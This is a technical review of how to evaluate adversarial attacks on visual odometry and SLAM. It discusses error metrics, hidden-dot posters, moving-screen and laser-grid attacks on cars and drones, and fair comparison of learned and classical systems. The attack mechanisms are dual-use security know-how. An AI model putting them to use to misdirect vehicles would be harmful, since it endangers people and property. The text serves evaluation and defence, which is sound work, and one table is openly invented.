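Sturm, Burgard and Cremers, in *Evaluating Egomotion and Structure-from-Motion Approaches Using the TUM RGB-D Benchmark*, give the standard definitions of two metrics. The relative pose error (RPE) compares the estimated and true motion over a fixed interval of $\Delta$ frames:

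$$E_i = \big(Q_i^{-1}Q_{i+\Delta}\big)^{-1}\big(P_i^{-1}P_{i+\Delta}\big), \qquad \text{RPE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-\Delta}\sum_i \|\mathrm{trans}(E_i)\|^2}$$

Here $Q_i$ is the true pose, $P_i$ the estimated pose and $n$ the number of poses. The rotation part of $E_i$ gives a rotational RPE in the same way. With $\Delta = 1$, RPE is the error per frame, and with $\Delta = 30$, it is the error per second for a camera running at 30 frames per second.

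For the absolute trajectory error (ATE), software first fits the whole estimated trajectory to the true one and then computes the remaining distance between matching positions:

$$\text{ATE} = \min_{c,R,t}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big\|p_i - (c\,R\,\hat p_i + t)\big\|^2}$$

where $p_i$ and $\hat p_i$ are the true and estimated positions, and $c$, $R$ and $t$ are the scale, rotation and shift of the fit. According to Zhang and Scaramuzza (2018), in *A Tutorial on Quantitative Trajectory Evaluation for Visual(-Inertial) Odometry*, the right kind of fit depends on the sensor. A single camera without a source of scale needs $c$, while for a stereo pair it should stay at 1.

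The KITTI benchmark uses segments of fixed length instead of fixed time:

$$e_t = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{(i,j)\in F}\frac{\|\mathrm{trans}(E_{ij})\|}{\ell_{ij}}, \qquad e_r = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{(i,j)\in F}\frac{\angle(E_{ij})}{\ell_{ij}}$$

$E_{ij}$ is the relative error between frames $i$ and $j$, $\ell_{ij}$ is the distance driven between them (100, 200 and so on up to 800 metres), $\angle$ is the angle of the rotation error, and $F$ is the set of all segments. Translation error is given as a percentage of the distance, and rotation error in degrees per 100 metres.

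The next table shows the three metrics for five kinds of error on the same straight 200-metre road. The values follow from the formulas above, with one segment starting at every possible frame and a scale factor included in the ATE. The figures for random errors are typical values.

| Error in the estimate | Rotational RPE, one frame | Segment error over 100 m | ATE | Position error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
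| Yaw bias of 0.05° per frame | 0.05° | 4.4% | 1.3 m | 17.5 m |
| Random yaw error of 0.05° per frame | 0.05° | 0.5% | 0.1 m | 1.4 m |
| One jump of 10° in the first step | 0.71° | 0.2% | 0 m | 35 m |
| One jump of 10° halfway | 0.71° | 8.7% | 2.5 m | 17.4 m |
| Every step 1% too short | 0° | 1.0% | 0 m | 2 m |

### Where the metrics mislead

RPE depends only on the size of the errors. The first two rows have the same RPE, although their final position errors differ by a factor of twelve. Adding a bias of 0.005 degrees to random errors of 0.05 degrees raises the rotational RPE by only half a per cent, but after 200 frames the bias alone causes 1.7 metres of position error. Chawla and colleagues reported their attacks on yaw as multiples of the clean RPE, so their figures do not show how much heading error accumulated.

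The result also depends on the averaging method. Sturm and colleagues use the root mean square and note that some researchers prefer the mean or the median, which give less weight to outliers. If one frame in 200 has an error of 10 degrees and the rest have none, the root mean square is 0.71 degrees, the mean is 0.05 degrees and the median is 0.

Sturm and colleagues usually found translational RPE sufficient, because a rotation error becomes a translation error as the camera moves on. But over an interval of one frame ($\Delta = 1$) this has not yet happened, so all four yaw errors in the table give a translational RPE of exactly zero. For $\Delta = 30$, the yaw bias produces a translational error of 38 centimetres.

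ATE can also understate the error, because the fit removes part of it. With a yaw bias, the estimated path is a gentle curve, and the fit turns it by about 5 degrees so that it crosses the true road twice. Without the fit, the root mean square distance between the two paths would be 7.8 metres instead of 1.3. The fit removes a constant scale error completely, so a car that is 2 metres short of its estimated position can have an ATE of zero.

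ATE also depends on when an error occurs. Daum, De Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Trajectories from Positions Alone*, summarise earlier work showing that a single early error tends to raise ATE more than a late one. That is true when the fit uses only the start of the trajectory. If it uses the whole of a straight route, a jump in the first step disappears, as the third row shows. In *A Photometrically Calibrated Benchmark For Monocular Visual Odometry* (2016), inserting the same jump (a rotation of 10 degrees or a change of scale to 0.8) at different times in a trajectory gave different errors.

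For an attack test, the simplest remedy is to fit the alignment on the stretch before the patch comes into view and use that alignment for the rest of the route. This stretch should contain a bend, because positions on a straight line do not determine the rotation around that line. It should also be long, because a small error in the fitted heading causes a position error that grows with distance. On recorded data, the tester can also measure the distance between the clean and attacked estimates directly, without alignment, because both start from the same pose, as long as both runs use the same scale.

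KITTI's segment errors require no fit of position or heading, but they are usually averaged over several segment lengths, which hides the difference between bias and noise. A yaw bias of 0.05 degrees per metre gives an error of 5 degrees per 100 metres at any segment length. Random errors of the same size give 0.5 degrees per 100 metres over 100-metre segments and less than 0.2 over 800-metre segments. Plotting $e_r$ against segment length therefore separates bias from noise. Segment errors are also a poor measure of a brief attack on a long route, because most segments do not include the patch, and they cannot be computed for flights shorter than 100 metres.

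Nemcovsky and colleagues avoided the problems of fitting by comparing final positions from a common start. Sturm and colleagues call this a common but poor choice because early rotation errors affect the result more than later ones. It is a poor measure of an estimator's general quality, but when a vehicle steers by the estimate, early errors do cause more displacement. An attack report should therefore include the final position error alongside the other metrics.

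Two newer proposals solve problems that attack tests only partly share. Outdoor references such as satellite positioning often give positions without orientations, and for these Daum and colleagues propose a drift error that compares the distances travelled:

$$\text{DE} = \left|1 - \frac{\Delta s^{\text{est}}}{\Delta s^{\text{ref}}}\right|$$

It is zero for the first four rows of the table, because a yaw error does not change the length of the path. It would also be zero for every patch that Nemcovsky and colleagues tested, since they gave TartanVO the true length of each step.

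In *What's Wrong with the Absolute Trajectory Error?*, Lee and Civera (2022) address another weakness of ATE, that a few extreme positions can dominate it and mask differences in the rest of the trajectory. Their alternative aligns the trajectories by medians and caps large errors. *Alignment Scores* (2024) also reports that a single extreme outlier can make ATE useless. But if a patch throws the estimate off for the last tenth of a route, those positions are the outliers, and a robust metric reduces their influence. Such a metric is suitable for measuring how accurate the rest of the trajectory was, but a tester should not use it alone to judge an attack.

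### Frames without a pose

When an estimator loses track, the published error depends on how the evaluation treats the lost frames and how the estimator recovers. Suppose it loses track for 20 frames while the car moves 1 metre per frame, then finds its place on a stored map. If the evaluation omits the lost frames, no error appears. If the software fills the gap with the last known pose, the error climbs to 20 metres and then drops back to zero. An estimator without a map might instead resume from its last pose and stay 20 metres behind for the rest of the route.

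Many papers don't state how they count tracking failures, but Luo and colleagues do. They count a run as failed if the system loses track for more than half of the frames, and a drive as failed if at least three of five runs fail. For partly tracked runs, they compute errors only over the tracked parts. The averages are still hard to compare because a system's average leaves out the drives it failed. On their NIO-Fisheye city drives, the classical system OpenVSLAM has an average ATE of 20.6 metres, and Luo and colleagues' own system has an average of 93.1 metres. But OpenVSLAM completed only one of the five drives, and on that drive Luo and colleagues' system had an error of 28.0 metres.

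Reporting failures and accuracy separately is clearer. *Not Losing Your Way* (2026) studies robots that mark floors and walls to give their cameras something to track. For its repeated trials, it reports the probability that the estimate diverges and the accuracy of the runs that did not diverge.

A system with loop closure revises old poses, so its final trajectory can look accurate even if the vehicle received wrong poses during the run. An attack test should store each pose as the system first outputs it and compute the errors from those poses.

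### How much learned odometry drifts without an attack

Luo and colleagues measured the clean drift of five pose networks, each trained jointly with a depth network, much as SC-Depth is. SC-DepthV3 is a successor to SC-Depth. S2D-FVO, their own design, combines learned image features and a depth network with bundle adjustment. The figures are KITTI segment errors.

| System | Position drift, KITTI-360 | Heading drift per 100 m, KITTI-360 | Position drift, NIO-Fisheye | Heading drift per 100 m, NIO-Fisheye |
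|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite-Mono | 13.9% | 3.2° | 20.8% | 5.5° |
| Monodepth2 | 14.0% | 2.4° | 19.7% | 3.7° |
| Manydepth2 | 15.6% | 3.3° | 15.8% | 3.8° |
| SC-DepthV3 | 18.4% | 5.6° | 43.9% | 5.9° |
| RA-Depth | 32.2% | 7.4° | 21.2% | 5.6° |
| S2D-FVO | 4.5% | 0.3° | 11.2% | 1.1° |

The yaw bias in the worked example is 5 degrees per 100 metres, about as much as several of these networks drift without an attack. For S2D-FVO, the same bias would be 17 times its clean heading drift on KITTI-360. If a network's clean drift is large and to the left, a patch that turns the estimate to the right may bring it closer to the truth.

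The test is difficult for the pose networks because they were designed for ordinary lenses but the images come from fisheye cameras, and the KITTI-360 camera points sideways. Luo and colleagues also had an interest in showing the weakness of rival designs. On the other hand, they trained their depth network on eight of the nine KITTI-360 drives in the odometry test. If the pose networks learned from the same drives, they might drift more on unfamiliar roads. Part of S2D-FVO's advantage may come from its loop closure.

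The NIO-Fisheye results also give a real example of low RPE with high drift. Manydepth2 has an average rotational RPE of 0.21 degrees, compared with 0.68 degrees for S2D-FVO, but its heading drift over long segments is more than three times as large. This is probably because the errors of S2D-FVO largely cancel while those of Manydepth2 accumulate, although loop closure could contribute.

Systems that combine learned matching with bundle adjustment also drift on long drives. Zhang and colleagues report ATE after scale alignment on the KITTI odometry recordings. On a drive of 3,724 metres, the error was 109 metres for both DPVO and DROID-VO, 64 for TartanVO and 16 for their own system, STVO, which makes the flow consistent over several frames. On a drive of 1,705 metres, the error was 63 metres for DPVO, 73 for DROID-VO, 33 for TartanVO and 17 for STVO. It is surprising that TartanVO did better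 than DPVO here, because it did worse indoors. The reason may be that TartanVO does not estimate step lengths itself. If the evaluation used true lengths instead, that removed scale drift for TartanVO alone.

Short indoor routes give much smaller errors. *Not Losing Your Way* reports a baseline error of 0.56 metres at 0.5 metres per second and 0.88 metres at 3 metres per second in a 33-metre corridor with few visual features. That baseline combines the camera with an inertial sensor. A tester should therefore measure clean drift at the same speed and on the same kind of route as the attack, rather than rely on a figure from another data set.

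### What a test report should contain

The tester needs to report a clean run and a random-pattern control alongside every attacked run, using the same frames and alignment. The tester can then subtract the clean yaw estimate from the attacked one frame by frame. The average signed difference is the bias that the patch causes, and the spread of the differences is the noise.

A curve of position error against distance, with marks where the patch enters and leaves the view, is more informative than any single number. Heading error should be plotted against the same distance axis, because it predicts how the position error will continue. The report should also state the type of alignment, the frames used for it, the RPE interval, the source of scale and how the clocks were synchronised. At 10 metres per second, an offset of 50 milliseconds between the camera and the reference system adds half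 a metre of apparent error along the path.

An evaluation should report the share of lost frames for each condition and the rule for filling or omitting them. If the patch causes more lost frames than the random pattern, the extra losses are an effect of the attack even when the remaining poses are accurate.

Papers should report results for each route separately, including the worst. Luo and colleagues give the median of five runs, as is common for systems with random elements. Zhang and colleagues chose the mean for DPVO because the median tends to exclude outliers. The choice matters greatly in attack tests because a patch that causes large errors in two of five runs can leave the median almost unchanged. Publishing all five values avoids having to choose between the mean and the median.

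Recovery requires the recording to continue after the patch has left the view. *A Photometrically Calibrated Benchmark For Monocular Visual Odometry* offers a suitable method, which fits the estimate to the true path once at the start and once at the end. Applied to a stretch before the patch and a stretch after it, the two fits $T_{\text{before}}$ and $T_{\text{after}}$ give

$$T_{\text{drift}} = T_{\text{after}}\,T_{\text{before}}^{-1}$$

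which separates into a change of scale, a rotation and a shift. The same calculation for the clean run shows how much of each would have occurred anyway. The tester should also count the frames until the error per frame is back in its clean range. A pose network that takes only two frames should recover as soon as neither contains the patch. DPVO keeps earlier frames in its window and may need longer. In both cases the heading error remains, so the recording should run for at least another 100 metres, or as far as the vehicle would normally travel before something corrects its heading.

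## Testing classical feature-based odometry

Classical feature-based odometry assumes that the corners in a scene look different from one another and don't move. An attacker has no network gradient to follow, but can violate the first assumption with a pattern of identical dots and the second with a moving picture.

### From corners to a pose

ORB-SLAM3 finds corners with the FAST test. As Ebine and colleagues explain, the test compares a pixel with 16 others on a circle around it and accepts it as a corner if nine consecutive ones differ enough from it in brightness. Each corner's ORB descriptor is a string of 256 bits, each recording which of two nearby pixels is brighter. Two corners match if their strings differ in only a few bits.

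A printed grid of identical dots gives many corners the same binary descriptor, apart from noise, so the software can only tell the dots apart by their position. ORB-SLAM3 normally assumes that the camera keeps moving as it did in the last frame, and searches for each point near where that motion would put it.

Suppose the dots are 12 pixels apart in the image and move 8 pixels to the right between two frames. If the software predicts this shift, the dot nearest the predicted position is the correct match. If it predicts no shift, perhaps because the camera has only just started to turn, the nearest dot is 4 pixels to the left and is the wrong match. The prediction must be accurate to within 6 pixels, half the spacing.

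Many matchers also drop a match if the second-best candidate is almost as good. On a grid of dots, this removes most false matches but leaves fewer points to track, which matters in a scene with little other texture.

### How many trials RANSAC needs

As Scaramuzza notes in his lecture *Multiple View Geometry 3*, the algorithms that compute motion from matched points all assume that the matches are correct. RANSAC has to find a sample of $s$ matches that are all correct. To do so with probability $p$, it needs $N = \log(1-p)/\log(1-w^s)$ trials, which rises steeply as the share $w$ of correct matches falls. With $s = 5$ and $p$ at 99 per cent, it needs about 145 trials if half the matches are correct, but about 14,400 if only 20 per cent are. In the second case, a system that stops after 1,000 trials has only a 27 per cent chance of finding a correct sample.

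Smaller samples need far fewer trials. When half the matches are correct, samples of eight matches need 1,177 trials and samples of one need 7, according to lecture slides from TU Graz. *1-Point-RANSAC Structure from Motion for Vehicle-Mounted Cameras by Exploiting Non-holonomic Constraints* needs only one match per sample because a wheeled vehicle cannot slide sideways, which restricts its possible motions. With 20 per cent correct matches, this method would need 21 trials instead of 14,400.

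### When false matches agree

The formula does not account for whether the false matches agree with one another, which determines which motion RANSAC selects. Suppose that of 300 matches, 120 are correct, 150 are false matches on a poster, and 30 are false for other reasons. If the 150 poster matches imply many different displacements, no false motion gets much support, and RANSAC finds the true one after about 450 trials.

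If the 150 matches all fit a single false motion, RANSAC chooses it over the true motion, which only 120 matches fit. Extra trials do not help, because RANSAC needs only about 145 to find the larger group and picks it whenever it finds both. The one-match version has the same weakness if the false motion looks like a turn. It should resist a false upward motion better, because a car on a flat road can't move that way.

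Matching errors on a grid of dots can be scattered, if they come from noise, or the same for every dot, if they come from a wrong prediction. In the example above, all the matches on the grid are off by 12 pixels in the same direction, which corresponds to a false turn of about one degree at a focal length of 700 pixels.

ORB-SLAM3 uses RANSAC mainly to initialize a map and to relocalize after losing track. During normal tracking, it fits the pose to all matches, limiting the influence of those with large errors and then discarding those matches. The fit starts from the predicted pose, which helps while the prediction is good, but a large group of false matches that agree with each other can still pull the estimate away from the true pose.

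### Repeated texture hidden in posters

In *Adversary is on the Road*, Chen and colleagues used this weakness in an attack. They first put a pattern of identical dots beside a road and ran ORB-SLAM2, the predecessor of ORB-SLAM3, while driving past it. The system matched the points outside the pattern correctly but failed to match those inside it.

They then trained a network to hide such dots in advertising posters, with a loss of three parts:

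$$L_{\text{total}} = \alpha L_c + \beta L_f + \gamma L_e$$

$L_c$ keeps the poster's overall appearance close to the original, and $L_f$ brings its fine texture closer to a pattern of alternating black and white dots. $L_e$ uses recordings of the site to make the poster stand out from its surroundings while looking similar from one frame to the next. The attack should therefore cause false matches, but it cannot control the direction of the resulting error because none of the terms contains the estimated pose.

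Chen and colleagues tested five systems. DynaSLAM extends ORB-SLAM2 by filtering out moving objects, but this does not remove a stationary poster. Two others, pl-SVO and SVO Pro, descend from SVO, which tracks small image areas by their brightness instead of matching descriptors. They tested with a BMW X3 on routes of 20 to 80 metres, a small wheeled robot on indoor routes of 5 to 20 metres, and four public datasets. The table gives root mean square position errors in metres, without and with the attack.

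| System | Car, rural area | Robot, corridor | KITTI 07 | 4Seasons, countryside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORB-SLAM2 | 12.14 → 20.30 | 2.15 → lost | 3.31 → 20.39 | 5.27 → 26.03 |
| ORB-SLAM3 | 13.92 → 25.40 | 1.52 → 7.02 | 3.37 → 14.50 | 3.22 → 11.59 |
| DynaSLAM | 13.03 → lost | 1.98 → 5.77 | 3.25 → 23.20 | 5.63 → 17.29 |
| pl-SVO | 15.36 → 22.92 | 5.50 → lost | 17.62 → 23.21 | 10.17 → lost |
| SVO Pro | 12.03 → 25.64 | 5.39 → 9.16 | 14.77 → 21.82 | 12.49 → lost |

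Each of the three settings had 25 combinations of system and place. Under attack, the systems lost track in three combinations with the car, three with the robot and seven on the datasets. According to the paper's text, all five systems lost track on the datasets, but its table shows complete runs for ORB-SLAM3 and DynaSLAM on every recording.

In their abstract, Chen and colleagues report localisation errors of up to 713 per cent. This figure matches DynaSLAM's result on KITTI 07, where the error rose from 3.25 to 23.20, a ratio of 7.14. The figure is therefore the attacked error as a percentage of the clean one, and the increase is 614 per cent. It also comes from a recording to which the patch was added digitally. The largest ratio of attacked to clean error was 2.4 in the table for the car and 4.6 for the robot.

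The pasted patches measured 80 by 80 pixels, about 1.4 per cent of a KITTI image. The software fitted them into each frame with an affine transformation, which can stretch and slant a patch but cannot make its far side smaller, as a real camera would. The paper gives the length of the altered segments as 20 to 40, without a unit. Seconds seem more likely than frames, because a plot for KITTI 07 shows an attack that lasts 40 seconds.

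In two of the examples, the estimates showed no movement: the corridor robot appeared to stay in one place, and a car in one of the recordings appeared to stop after 35 metres. A repeated pattern could cause this, because if the software looks for each dot near its old position, it finds an identical one within half a spacing, however far the camera has moved. Chen and colleagues do not show the displacements of the false matches, so this explanation remains untested.

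In another test, ORB-SLAM3 steered the robot along a corridor 2 metres wide. The robot drove straight to its destination when there was no patch, but with a patch, the map showed a curved corridor and the robot turned towards the wall.

### How strong the evidence is

The car results are the weakest because the clean errors are so large. ORB-SLAM3's clean error was 13.92 metres in the rural test, at least 17 per cent of a route no longer than 80 metres. On KITTI 07, a drive of about 700 metres, its clean error was 3.37 metres. No car could use an estimate as poor as the rural one, so the set-up probably had a fault in its calibration, scale or alignment before the attack.

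The alignment is a likely cause. If it can shift, rotate and rescale the estimated path to fit the true one, the remaining error on a straight 80-metre route at constant speed can't exceed $80/\sqrt{12}$, or about 23 metres, because the fit can always shrink the estimate to a single point in the middle of the route. The error under attack is 25.40 metres, which is above this limit. Chen and colleagues probably used a different alignment, or none, but they don't say which, or where the scale came from.

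Chen and colleagues' test of a defence raises doubts about how repeatable the errors are, because it lists attacked errors again for four of the same places. For pl-SVO in the parking garage, the attacked error is 21.51 metres in one table and 4.09 in the other, compared with a clean error of 13.32. For ORB-SLAM3 in the library, it is 5.81 metres in one and 10.31 in the other. Swapped rows could explain part of this, since two values for ORB-SLAM3 in the first table reappear under pl-SVO in the second. If the differences come from separate runs instead, ordinary variation is as large as the effect of the attack.

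In tests across different weather, light and traffic, the factor by which the attack multiplied ORB-SLAM3's error depended mostly on how accurate the clean run was. In seven of the eight conditions in which ORB-SLAM3 completed the attacked run, the attacked error stayed between 14 and 16 metres, while the clean error ranged from 3 to 13. With fewer than five moving objects in the scene, the patch raised the error from 3.26 to 16.06 metres. With more than ten, the error was already 13.20 metres without a patch and rose only to 14.05 with one, so ordinary traffic raised the error nearly as much as the patch did.

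Chen and colleagues do not report the most important control, which is the position error for an ordinary high-contrast poster of the same size in the same place. They checked their defence for false alarms in scenes with real billboards, but that test did not measure how much the billboards affected the estimated position.

Chen and colleagues ran two other comparisons. In the first, they changed the brightness of randomly chosen pixels. ORB-SLAM2 rarely selected these pixels as corners, and its map was unaffected. This is a weak control, because an ordinary poster contains letters and edges that FAST readily selects. The second comparison used a poster with hidden dots that they had not adjusted to the site. It had only a slight effect, which they attribute to ORB-SLAM2 choosing corners elsewhere in the scene. Repeated texture alone was evidently not enough. The adjusted poster may have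 worked better because it caused more false matches, or simply because it attracted more corners.

The original poster, before the network altered it, would make the best control. A version with dots of the same size and contrast in irregular positions would show whether repetition matters. If regular and irregular dots caused the same error, the error would come from contrast and not from false matches between identical dots.

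The dataset results are more convincing than those from the car, at least for the three ORB-based systems. Their clean errors on KITTI 07 are small for the length of the drive, and with a patch they rise by a factor of four to seven. Adding the patch in software can also leave every other pixel unchanged, so differences in traffic or driving do not affect the comparison. These results still lack the poster control, and they do not show how large a printed poster's effect would be.

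### Patterns that move

A moving picture on a screen can make the software compute a false motion even if it matches every point correctly, whereas a printed poster has to cause false matches. Since all the points on the screen move together, RANSAC counts them as support for the same false motion.

Zhang and Mori report that their simulated patch with moving content caused serious deviations, but their abstract gives no error figures, so it is unclear how the attack compares with a printed patch.

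Ebine and colleagues tested the idea in more detail, using ORB-SLAM3 and a stationary camera facing a screen for 30 seconds. They avoided repetitive patterns because false matches could make the system lose track and end the deception. Their main pattern was black-and-white noise with coarse and fine shapes. The FAST detector found about 11,400 corners per frame in it, compared with about 1,600 in an artistic pattern and none in a checkerboard.

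FAST found no corners on the checkerboard because it requires nine consecutive pixels, all light or all dark, on a circle of 16. Where four squares meet, the circle crosses two light and two dark quarters of only about four pixels each. With the checkerboard on the screen, ORB-SLAM3 usually did not start.

The number of corners did not determine the size of the error. In the test with a real projector, the artistic pattern produced the largest shift, 252 metres, with only about a seventh as many corners as the noise. This is plausible because ORB-SLAM3 keeps a limited number of corners from each frame.

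The 252 metres may not be real metres. ORB-SLAM3 can run on a single camera without a known scale, and its unit of length then depends on the distance to the scene. With the noise pattern at noon, the shift fell from 231 metres at a screen distance of 0.8 metres to 152 metres at 1.3 metres, but the shift multiplied by the distance stayed nearly constant, between 184 and 200. With a correct scale, a pattern moving at a fixed speed across the screen would have produced about the same shift from every distance. The results clearly show that a still camera appeared to move, but the 252 metres probably depend on an arbitrary unit. For the same reason, the smaller shifts farther from the screen need not mean the attack was weaker.

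The share of the view that the screen fills is a better measure of the attack's limits. In simulation, both the noise and the artistic pattern caused large shifts when the screen filled 54 per cent of the view. At 46 per cent, the noise made ORB-SLAM3 lose track after a shift of 13 metres, while the artistic pattern still produced a shift of 93 metres. At 39 per cent, the system lost track with both. These results roughly fit a majority vote between the screen and the still scene around it, although the outcome depends on which corners the system selects as well as on area.

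Ebine and colleagues then had a simulated drone fly through a warehouse towards a screen. The picture on the screen moved downwards, so ORB-SLAM3 estimated that the drone was rising and the controller made it descend. With a screen 12 metres wide, the true path ended about 70 metres below the starting point. The drone had started on the ground and was meant to fly at 3 metres, so the simulation evidently let it pass through the floor, whereas a real drone would have crashed. The deviation shrank with smaller screens, as expected if the effect depends on how much of the camera's view the screen fills.

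They describe the attack as unlikely outdoors, where they expect drones to rely on other systems. In the tests with a still camera, the screen also had to be about a metre away to fill enough of the view. A larger screen could be farther away, but it would be easier to notice.

### Light on the ground below a drone

Attacks that show a vehicle false motion are older than the attacks on visual SLAM. In *Controlling UAVs with Sensor Input Spoofing Attacks*, Davidson, Wu and colleagues (2016) misled the optical-flow sensors of two consumer drones, the AR.Drone 2.0 and the APM 2.5 ArduCopter. These sensors record images of the ground to help the drone hold its position. Corners in the images are tracked from frame to frame with the Lucas-Kanade method, which estimates the small shift that best aligns the brightness around each corner.

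The survey *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) describes how the attack worked. A laser projected a grid of light onto the ground, and the corner detector identified the grid's points as features of the floor. When the grid moved, the sensor registered this as the drone drifting.

If the grid moves 10 centimetres to the right, a drone that sees only the grid measures an apparent drift of 10 centimetres to the left. The controller corrects for this by moving the drone to the right, in the same direction as the light. If the grid supplies only half of the tracked points and the sensor takes a plain average, the first correction is 5 centimetres.

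Davidson and colleagues proposed RANSAC and a weighted version of it as a defence. RANSAC can reject the laser points while the floor supplies more matches than the laser grid does. On a smooth floor with few corners, the grid can supply more matches, and RANSAC then fits the motion to the laser points instead. The result of a test therefore depends as much on the floor as on the laser. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) lists projected light and adversarial patches among the threats to drone cameras.

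### Checking why an attack works

Errors in classical systems are fairly easy to trace to their causes, because each match is a pair of pixel positions that the tester can store. For every frame, the tester should count the matches on the pattern and in the rest of the scene, and record how many of each survive the outlier tests. If the true motion and the distance to the pattern are known, as in simulation, the tester can also calculate where each point should have moved and identify false matches.

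These records distinguish the two types of attack. With hidden dots, many matches on the poster should be wrong by about one dot spacing or a multiple of it. With a moving picture, the matches should follow the picture correctly but be inconsistent with the camera's motion. If an attacked run shows neither, the pattern may have harmed the estimate because the detector picked corners on the poster instead of in better places, as it might with any busy poster.

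The natural control for a moving pattern is the same pattern held still. The tester can then run the pattern at several speeds and in the opposite direction. If the false motion causes the error, the estimate should shift faster as the pattern speeds up, at least until the matcher can no longer match its features, and shift the opposite way when the pattern reverses.

Each condition also needs several runs. RANSAC draws its samples at random, and ORB-SLAM3 builds its map in parallel with tracking, so two runs on the same recording can differ even without an attack. Mapping can also add errors, since identical posters in two places may cause a false loop closure. Turning loop closure off for the first round of tests lets testers measure the damage to the odometry alone.

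## Comparing learned and classical odometry fairly

Published attacks on odometry nearly always target one kind of system. Nemcovsky and colleagues made their patches for TartanVO and tested them only on it. In *Adversary is on the Road*, Chen and colleagues tested their dotted posters only on systems with classical matching. The universal patch multiplied TartanVO's error on unseen routes by 2.4, and a pasted poster multiplied ORB-SLAM3's error on KITTI 07 by 4.3. The routes, patch sizes, attackers' knowledge and clean errors all differed, so the smaller increase doesn't mean that TartanVO is safer.

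### What has to be the same

In a fair comparison, the tester inserts each pattern into the recordings once, stores the frames and runs every system on them. Systems crop and shrink the frames differently, so the tester should also measure what fraction of the resulting image the pattern covers for each system.

A fair comparison also requires matching sensors and settings. In the KITTI tests of Hefny and colleagues, ORB-SLAM3 used a stereo pair, while two learned systems, S3PO-GS and GigaSLAM, used a single camera. A second camera supplies the scale and the depth of nearby points, so any advantage of ORB-SLAM3 in these tests may come from the extra camera. Loop closure also has to be off for every system, or on for every system that has it, and results with and without it have to be reported separately.

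Even without an attack, the measured error can depend heavily on who runs the software. On the simulated recording ME000, Cioffi and Scaramuzza measured a position error of 0.17 metres for ORB-SLAM3, while Chen and colleagues, in *Salient Sparse Visual Odometry*, reported 13.67 metres. For DPVO, both report 0.13 metres. Cioffi and Scaramuzza tuned every system for each data set, which may explain part of the gap. The two papers also seem to treat lost tracking differently, since Chen and colleagues give an ORB-SLAM3 error for several recordings on which Cioffi and Scaramuzza report that it lost track. A fair comparison therefore needs one tester to run all the systems, with their settings fixed before the first adversarial patch is tried.

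A fair comparison requires the attacker to know equally much about each system, which is hard to arrange. ORB-SLAM3 has no network gradient, but an attacker can rewrite parts of a classical system to make them differentiable. *A survey on Kornia* (2020) describes a software library with differentiable versions of the Harris corner detector and of SIFT, a classical way to describe image points. An earlier paper on the library, *Kornia* (2019), uses them to set up an attack. It takes two images that don't match, chooses a homography, and changes the images so that SIFT matching returns a useful number of matches consistent with that homography. RANSAC selects matches that agree with one another in this way.

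ORB is harder to attack with gradients because each bit of its descriptor flips when one pixel becomes brighter than another, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The attacker needs a smooth approximation or a trial-and-error search. If that search is weaker than PGD, the classical system will look safer than it is. A tester can reduce this bias by attacking every system twice, once with the strongest attack available for it and once with a trial-and-error search that is the same for all systems, uses only the estimated trajectories, and runs for the same number of trials. If the error is still rising when a search stops, the result is only a lower bound on the error an attacker could cause.

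### Why every system needs its own patch

The next table gives invented numbers for a learned and a classical system on the same route, with three textures on the same board.

| Texture on the board (invented data) | Learned system | Classical system |
|---|---|---|
| Random texture | 1.2 m error, 0% of frames lost | 1.0 m error, 1% lost |
| Patch made for the learned system | 4.2 m, 0% lost | 1.1 m, 1% lost |
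| Patch made for the classical system | 1.4 m, 0% lost | 6.0 m, 30% lost |

The damage that patch $i$ does to system $j$ is its error with the patch minus its error with the random texture:

$$D_{ij} = e_j(P_i) - e_j(P_{\text{random}})$$

The patch made to attack the learned system causes 3.0 metres of error in that system and 0.1 metres in the classical one, so a tester who makes only this patch would recommend the classical system. The patch made to attack the classical system causes 5.0 metres of error and many lost frames in that system, but only 0.2 metres of error in the learned one. Comparing the worst case for each system therefore reverses the ranking. Both systems would be fairly safe against an attacker who used the patch made for the other system.

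Pao, Lai and Lin (2024), in *Adversarial Patch for 3D Local Feature Extractor*, ran half of such a comparison on pairs of still images. They made patches for SuperPoint, a network that detects and describes distinctive points, and also tried the best ones on SIFT. They placed two patches in each scene, shaped so that the first patch in one view would resemble the second in the other. For both SuperPoint and SIFT, they matched the points, estimated the homography between the views with RANSAC, and checked whether the homography put the image corners within three pixels of their true positions.

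The share of correct corners fell from 51 to 33 per cent with SuperPoint and from 59 to 55 per cent with SIFT. Pao and colleagues made no patch for SIFT, so the smaller drop doesn't show that the classical method is more robust. Both methods used RANSAC, so it can't explain the difference.

A plain chessboard brought SuperPoint down to 39 per cent and SIFT to 54. This unoptimised pattern did two-thirds as much damage to SuperPoint as the optimised patch did, and about as much damage to SIFT. Pao and colleagues point out that SuperPoint's early training used synthetic shapes much like chessboards. The patches that they optimised without starting from a chessboard did less harm than the plain chessboard.

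### A learned detector in front of a classical back end

In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms*, Gkeka, Sun and colleagues attacked GCN-SLAM, a partly learned and partly classical system. It combines GCNv2, a network that detects and describes image points, with the back end of ORB-SLAM2. They used recordings from the TUM data set, which pairs colour images with depth images from an indoor camera.

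Gkeka and colleagues computed the attack using InceptionResNetV2, a network that classifies photographs, and not GCNv2. They applied FGSM to every frame to raise the classifier's error. FGSM moves nearly every pixel value up or down by exactly the attack strength $\epsilon$. The paper doesn't state the scale of the pixel values. If they run from 0 to 1, a strength of 0.10 is about 25 of 255 brightness levels, six times the strongest setting in the targeted attacks on SC-Depth. If they run from −1 to 1, it is about 13 levels.

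| TUM recording | Frames lost: clean | at 0.05 | at 0.10 | Position error: clean | at 0.05 | at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fr1_360 | 0% | 75.7% | 75.8% | 0.21 m | 0.30 m | 0.39 m |
| fr1_room | 0% | 0% | 38.5% | 0.16 m | 0.52 m | 0.63 m |
| fr1_floor | 14.0% | 14.7% | 26.8% | 0.33 m | 0.35 m | 0.47 m |
| fr1_desk2 | 0.2% | 0% | 0.6% | 0.04 m | 0.06 m | 0.07 m |
| fr1_desk | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.02 m | 0.03 m | 0.04 m |

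Neither the number of lost frames nor the average error would be enough alone. At strength 0.05 on fr1_360, the system lost three-quarters of the frames, but the average error rose by only 9 centimetres because the evaluation repeats the last known pose for each lost frame. On fr1_room, at the same strength, the system lost no frames, but its error more than tripled.

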